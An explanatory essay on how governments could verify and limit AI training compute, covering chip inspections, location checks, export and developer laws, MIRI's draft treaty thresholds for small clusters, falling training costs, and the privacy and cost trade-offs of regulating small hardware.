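*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because chips come from a narrow supply chain and several modest sites could work together on one training run. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but governments have to let the inspectors in.

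Comparing the hardware counted at a site with purchase records can reveal that some is missing. Epoch AI cites a press report that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had found equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Sales records alone would not have revealed this gap of about 50,000, though the gap does not prove where those GPUs went.

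A chip could also report its own location. It would sign its replies to several servers with a secret key, and each server would time the response:

maximum distance = signal speed × response time ÷ 2

Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives over fibre within 4 milliseconds of the request is at most 400 km away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the chip's key the main danger, since another device could then reply in its place.

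Nvidia already offers a related tool called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as a program that runs on the customer's servers and sends data to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell and newer chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

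The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not said what happens to a customer who refuses. TecnoAndroid reports that the company has set no date for the requirement and that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it remotely.

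Finding out what a site's chips are doing is harder than finding the site. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but an external link too slow for sharing training updates. The gap between the bandwidth needed to send out text and the bandwidth needed for training is smaller than it seemed in 2024. A GB200 rack generating 400,000 tokens per second sends out about 13 Mbit/s of text, while participants in Covenant-72B jointly trained a model using uploads of about 110 Mbit/s. A limit would have to fall between figures like these, and better compression of training updates would narrow the gap.

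Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify that countries follow rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. These three are closest to ready, but their effectiveness is uncertain. The technical methods still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state.

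The size limits in the table for images and power records are rough estimates.

| Source | What it reveals | Smallest site | What it cannot show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | buildings, cooling equipment | tens of MW | chips, users | in use |
| Thermal images | waste heat | 1 MW at best from Landsat | cause of the heat | in occasional use |
| Power connections and permits | planned load, applicant | any size for the utility; tens of MW in public files | number of AI chips, their use | in use |
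| Suppliers' records | buyer, delivery address | one server | resale, later moves | in use, but private |
| Chip sales | world total | none | location | in use |
| Cloud records | customer, chips, hours | one rented GPU | code, data, sites without a provider | in use for billing; reporting mostly proposed |
| Inspections | number and type of chips | any site that inspectors may enter | undeclared sites | in use by Nvidia; proposed for treaties |
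| Location checks | rough position of a chip | one chip | who uses it | in use for a small share of chips; bill pending |

### Laws on sites, chips and developers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required owners of very large clusters to report their location and capacity. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, the speed of about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, which need 73 MW of IT power. At 30% of that speed, a cluster would take 39 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and developers had to report any model trained with more than that. Heim and colleagues note that the order also told cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

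The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive covers much smaller sites. Data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power, enough for about 340 H100s, must report energy use and other environmental data every year, unless they serve only defence or civil protection. The reports do not have to cover chips or customers, so the directive could give a regulator a list of buildings to examine but would not identify the ones that train AI models.

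The American rule of November 2026 depends on who uses the chips. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance to a company based in China or certain other countries. That equals about 758 H100s or four GB200 racks. Linked data centres count together towards this threshold. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a customer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

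The rule makes suppliers responsible for learning about a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to give this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This creates some of the customer checks that Heim and colleagues proposed, but only to identify companies from restricted countries. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had previously sought a new law to regulate remote access, which leaves some doubt about whether it already has the authority to do so.

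The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not make location tracking compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who expects an inspection can move hardware beforehand. She says she has no legal experience, but her point is sound. Unannounced inspections would largely solve the problem.

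The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. The Senate has separately passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

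Other laws apply to developers, wherever their hardware is. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. About 3,900 H100s could perform that many operations in 100 days with less than 6 MW of IT power, so the law covers training runs at sites that are easy to miss in satellite images. Laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. All three laws rely heavily on developers to measure and report their own training.

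| Law | Applies to | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | clusters and developers | 10²⁰ operations per second; 10²⁶ operations in training | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | data centres | 500 kW of IT power | in force |
| US remote-access rule | chips and the data centres that use them | about 758 H100s | in force since 19 November; open for comments |
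| Chip Security Act | exported AI chips | advanced chips under export control | not yet passed |
| EU AI Act | developers | 10²⁵ operations in training | duties for these models in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | developers | 10²⁶ operations in training | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | developers | 10²⁶ operations in training | takes effect in January 2027 |

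### Secrecy, cost and concentrated power

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep inspectors out. A list of all large clusters would be useful to a saboteur, and someone with access to the servers might steal a model. Location checks reduce the risk of sabotage because they can reveal only the general area. To reduce the risk of theft, Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that both sides have examined and that analyse data without disclosing it. Many of these devices do not exist yet, so an agreement made soon would have to give inspectors real access or accept more uncertainty.

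The cost of supervision depends mostly on how many sites the rules cover. A gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion, so employing 50 inspectors there at $200,000 each would add less than 0.03% of that sum a year. Visiting all of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres would cost far more, and the 16-chip limit in one proposed treaty would add many server rooms. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out, partly to protect privacy. Companies fear losing customers to suppliers that impose fewer conditions. Baker and colleagues reply that reliable checks on how chips are used could replace some export bans and so allow more sales.

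The objection about power is harder to answer. If supervision runs through American cloud companies and chip designers, the US government gains influence over most of the world's AI capacity, and a few companies learn a great deal about their customers and competitors. Fleet Intelligence, for example, sends its data to Nvidia. Sastry and colleagues call for legal safeguards and regular reviews of what the controls cover, though they disagree among themselves about which controls are desirable. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Shared approval would matter most for chips that can be switched off remotely, because anyone who controls the switch could shut down a rival's data centre, whereas an inspector who counts chips gains only information.

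## Rules for small clusters and single machines

Any modern PC can train a small AI model, so a law on AI hardware needs a size below which it does not apply. The American remote-access rule starts at about 758 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wants governments to start at 16. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this limit as part of a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. MIRI's limits are strict because it expects that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Someone who considers that danger remote would see little reason to accept such strict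 limits.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty limits both the computation in a training run and the size of a cluster that may operate without supervision.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² operations | approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ operations | prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | 10²³ operations | prohibited |
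| Owning a cluster of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | registration and a monitored site |

To get approval, a developer would have to disclose its code, its data and the planned amount of computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The treaty organisation could make exceptions for safe purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Training a model with 9 billion parameters on about 185 billion tokens takes about 10²² operations, by the usual approximation (6 × parameters × training tokens). 10²⁴ operations are enough for ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. The smaller run costs about $11,000 and the larger one about $1.1 million at the 2025 rental price of $2 per H100-hour, assuming the chips run at half their 16-bit peak speed.

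MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but says nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take either, so MIRI chose a cautious maximum of 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the maximum by mid-2025. They chose 10²² as the threshold for monitoring because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident.

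Chips count together towards the cluster limit if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they are linked to work on the same task. Few homes have an internet connection that fast. Machines linked over the internet might fall outside a definition based on fast connections, so MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a limit on a cluster's memory.

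Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford. MIRI's *Summary* compares that many chips to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The common gaming GPUs in the Steam survey average 3.8% of an H100's 16-bit speed, so an H100 is about 26 times as fast. The *Summary* describes an H100 as 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, but that range fits only fast gaming cards. Typical households are therefore further below the limit than MIRI suggests.

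### Where server rooms and workstations fall

Suppose that each H100 sustains half of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about half of its 16-bit peak. Sixteen of them would then reach the monitoring threshold in:

10²² ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 million seconds ≈ 2 weeks

They would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and about 2,000 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶, the size of Grok 4's training run. Scher and colleagues estimate about one week for the treaty's lower threshold and two years for its upper one, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. MIRI notes that a two-year training run would be unprecedented and that someone might discover it.

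The table applies the 16-bit calculation to other hardware. It assumes that the model fits in memory and that the chips lose no time communicating with each other, so real runs would take longer, especially on gaming cards.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with one RTX 5090 | 0.21 | 3 years | 300 years |
| Workstation with four RTX PRO 6000s | 2 | 4 months | 32 years |
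| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| Two servers with eight H100s each | 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| Server with eight B200s | 18 | 13 days | 3.5 years |
| Server room filled with H100s (just under 100 kW) | 78 | 3 days | 10 months |
| One rack of 72 GB200s | 182 | 1.3 days | 4 months |

Even a very expensive workstation has only an eighth of the computing capacity allowed without registration. An owner of gaming cards would need 38 to 76 RTX 5090s to exceed this limit, depending on which of the card's number formats the treaty organisation used. A department with two H100 servers is exactly at the limit and does not have to register, but it would have to if it added a third. A full server room has five times the capacity allowed without registration and could reach the prohibited amount of training within a year.

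Newer chips already make the limit stricter than it was for the hardware MIRI had in mind. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 according to Nvidia's specifications, so a single server with eight of them needs registration. As chips improve, a limit fixed in H100-equivalents will cover more ordinary office servers.

Owners who register their hardware would often have to move it too. Scher and colleagues want owners of covered clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to put their chips in larger monitored facilities and use them remotely. They do not consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips remotely. But a hospital or factory that bought its own servers for privacy or quick responses would lose those advantages.

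Governments would also struggle to find all these clusters. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to locate, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. The draft's deadlines are also inconsistent. The main text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster and bring it under supervision, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period seems more realistic because small owners are hard to trace.

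### How falling training needs weaken the limits

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. They improve the design of the model, choose better training data and waste fewer calculations. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations shrinks to 10²⁴ is:

years = log(500) ÷ log(*r*)

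This gives about 5.7 years if *r* is 3, 3.5 years if it is 6 and 1.5 years if it is 60. The table shows what smaller hardware could do in a year at the same speeds as before.

| Size of the run after shrinking | Reduction from 5 × 10²⁶ | 3-fold per year | 6-fold per year | 60-fold per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's maximum | 500-fold | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
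| One year on 16 H100s | 2,000-fold | 6.9 years | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| One year on the workstation above | 16,000-fold | 8.8 years | 5.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 10²² operations, the monitoring threshold | 50,000-fold | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 2.6 years |
| One year on one RTX 5090 | 150,000-fold | 10.8 years | 6.7 years | 2.9 years |

Scher and colleagues take the 3-fold rate from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold, also from a 2024 study, probably the same one. If so, 3 and 6 are the central estimate and upper end of one analysis, not independent estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the treaty.

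### Why the estimated rates differ

The 3-fold estimate covers only pre-training. The higher estimates compare benchmark scores, which also improve through later training, such as reinforcement learning. These scores reflect more of what makes a model useful, but they can also rise because developers prepared the model for a particular test.

Comparing benchmark results over several years is difficult because old tests become too easy and developers replace them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that:

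expected score = S(slope of the benchmark × (ability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

S is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models connect the tests they did take. Using this scale, Ho and colleagues found faster gains in efficiency than earlier research had, though they describe their results as broadly consistent with it. The method reduces each model to one number, which hides differences between its ability at, say, programming and understanding images.

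The estimates also depend on whether they measure progress among leading developers or among those catching up. A company can train a small model on answers written by a larger one, which is much cheaper than being the first to reach the same ability. The 60-fold figure measures this kind of catching up. It is therefore relevant to small clusters, whose owners would mostly be imitating existing models, but it is a weaker guide to how quickly a small group could develop something new. Newer models also tend to reason at greater length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to inference.

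Finally, there is little data because companies seldom publish how much computation they used, so a few unusual models can change the result. For example, Grok 4 has the same estimated ability in the index by Ho and colleagues as OpenAI's o3, which came out three months earlier. If OpenAI used much less computation for o3, some of the 500-fold reduction in the table had already happened before Grok 4 existed, and a calculation that starts from Grok 4 makes later progress look faster than it was.

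A 3-fold annual rate is probably too low for setting hardware limits, because it leaves out later training. A 60-fold rate is poor evidence for long forecasts, because it comes from a short period when developers had many stronger models to learn from. MIRI itself says recent data suggest a rate well above 3-fold, but does not commit to a number.

All the dates in the table assume that the rate of progress stays constant and applies equally to every ability, but progress has been uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The table also leaves out memory limits. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, enough to train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters in a common set-up, and one RTX 5090 can train a model of only about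 2 billion. Reducing the computation needed is therefore not enough unless good models also become much smaller.

The table shows when small machines could produce a model as capable as Grok 4, which MIRI does not regard as catastrophic. It therefore does not predict when small machines become dangerous. A more dangerous model would probably need more computation to begin with, so it would take longer before small machines could produce one.

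### The case for ignoring small hardware

Many people would not regulate small clusters, because the most capable models are trained on enormous ones. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing for this reason, among others. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year, a rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the leading developers' effective computation grows 15-fold annually, while a fixed small cluster's grows only threefold. After two years, the ratio between them is 25 times as large. On this view, inspectors who spend their time on server rooms will neglect the sites where new dangers first appear.

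The usual reply is that a widening gap does not make small clusters safe. A model that could help someone create a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if a company elsewhere had a much more capable model. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from hidden chips depends on their absolute number rather than their share of the world total.

Better models might still help to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Scher and colleagues accept that defence could eventually win in some areas, but they expect a period when attackers can use a new ability and defenders have not yet repaired every system. They also doubt that society could defend itself against every weapon AI might help to create. How long small hardware can safely be ignored therefore depends on how far ahead defenders are. Gaming PCs now run models comparable to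 the best models of roughly 6 to 12 months earlier, though training such models still takes far more hardware than running them.

### Lower limits or restrictions on research

A fixed limit on computation no longer prevents an unacceptable level of ability once developers can reach that level with less computation than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues conclude that the cluster limit would have to fall as quickly as the computation needed for training. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents that fell threefold each year would be about 5 after one year, 2 after two and 0.6 after three. If it fell sixfold each year, it would be below half an H100 within two years. If it fell 60-fold, it would be 0.27 of an H100 after one year, slightly more than one RTX 5090.

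Lowering the limit can therefore only delay the problem. One reader of MIRI's explanation objects that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ operations, about 27 hours on one H100 at full speed. An RTX 5090 at half its peak speed would need 11 days. The reader calls such a limit very impractical to enforce and thinks governments should choose a plan that does not depend on it. Barnett also expects supervising hardware to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

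To slow the decline itself, MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Tracking 5,000 people is much easier than tracking hundreds of millions of GPUs, but more people than that could contribute to the research. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

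These restrictions would seriously limit scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea. They point to American law on nuclear weapons, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, discovers it. That precedent is weak. In 1979 the US government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. Research on efficient AI also has far more peaceful uses than research on bombs, since it makes training cheaper for everyone, including hospitals.

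Political support for falling limits may also be hard to find. MIRI's maximum of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. The treaty would also be stricter in effect, because it would forbid training above its limit, whereas the European and Californian laws impose duties on developers above theirs.

### Privacy and cost

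MIRI does not propose that governments monitor personal computers, and few people would want them to. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do it and call it "certainly not morally desirable". A home computer holds letters, photographs and financial records. A program that checked the GPU's activity would have to run all the time, and the owner would have to trust whoever controlled it.

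Even a very accurate program would make many mistakes. If it wrongly reported one in a thousand of the world's roughly 310 million gaming GPUs each year, the authorities would have 310,000 innocent owners to investigate. They could hardly do so without searching homes or reading private files.

The cost per unit of computing capacity also rises as sites become smaller. Suppose that an inspector costs $200,000 a year, or about $1,000 per working day:

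- Fifty inspectors at a gigawatt campus with 690,000 H100s cost about $14 per H100 per year.
- If server rooms hold 400,000 H100-equivalents in 10,000 rooms, an annual visit by two inspectors for two days costs $40 million, or $100 per H100-equivalent.
- Monitoring software for 310 million gaming GPUs at $10 each costs $3.1 billion a year, or about $260 per H100-equivalent.

Annual inspections of server rooms look affordable for governments, although the number of server rooms is an assumption and one visit a year would give far less certainty than permanent inspectors. Sending inspectors to every PC would cost over a trillion dollars a year at the same price per visit. If PCs were checked with software instead, the intrusion into private life would be a greater obstacle than the cost.

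Monitoring sales is less intrusive than monitoring use, because a seller's record shows that a customer owns the hardware but not what they do with it. Under the draft treaty, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that they notice when someone assembles a large cluster. Almost all gaming PCs would be exempt, but the DGX Station, Nvidia's fastest desktop machine, would not. Lower limits would eventually cover ordinary buyers too.

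Scher and colleagues also answer the broader charge that their treaty would help authoritarian governments. They concede that a state could misuse central control of chips and lists of researchers, but reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people unmatched power. They suggest safeguards such as a narrow legal mandate, transparency and shared control by several countries. Their comparison can persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else would be accepting new surveillance powers to prevent a danger they consider unlikely.

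### Regulating releases, developers or uses

Governments could leave small hardware unregulated and control which models reach it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett, but a few are enough to run it. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, needs only eight H100s to run, half of MIRI's limit of 16. That limit would therefore do nothing to control the use of a dangerous open-weight model of the same size.

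A rule on releasing models would apply to a small number of developers, before anyone else had a copy. Barnett puts the size of the largest open-weight models at about 1 TB, which takes less than a day to download at 100 Mbit/s. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A government could require tests before release and forbid the release only of models that failed, so all PC owners could still run the models that passed.

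Such a rule would also have drawbacks. Open-weight models give organisations control over their own data and let independent researchers study how a model works. One country's rule would not bind developers elsewhere, and several of the best open-weight models come from China. The rule also would not cover a model that was stolen or that its developer used in secret. Barnett's main objection is that a dangerous model should not exist at all, because no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Tests before release are sufficient only if the danger begins when others get the model, rather than while it is still inside the company that trained it.

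Rules for developers, like those of the EU, California and New York, avoid the question of which hardware to regulate. They leave hobbyists alone and cost much less than tracking chips. Courts could also make developers pay for the damage their models cause, giving companies a reason to be careful without a government inspecting their work. Barnett accepts that such systems do not need to monitor training comprehensively, but he thinks they offer considerably less assurance. Rival countries, for instance, cannot easily verify what developers report. Liability works best against a company with enough money to pay. It would hardly deter an anonymous group with one server, and no company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe.

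The laws in force also have thresholds based on training computation, so falling training needs affect them. If those needs fall sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ after 1.3 years. Legislators could add other criteria, such as the developer's size or test results, but a small developer with an efficient method might still escape a size criterion, and tests are possible only after training.

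Some dangerous uses also depend on things that are easier to control than computers. Making a virus takes biological materials and equipment, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders. These checks work whether the customer used a data centre, a gaming PC or no AI at all, and nobody has to monitor private computers. Criminal law covers fraud and hacking on any machine.

This approach is weakest where the harmful activity happens entirely on computers. An attack on a power company's software needs no special material, and the attacker may be in a country that will not prosecute. AI research is even harder to control, because using a model to design a better training method involves no victim or suspicious purchase. Barnett considers models that can automate such research especially dangerous, since they could reduce training needs further without any large training run.
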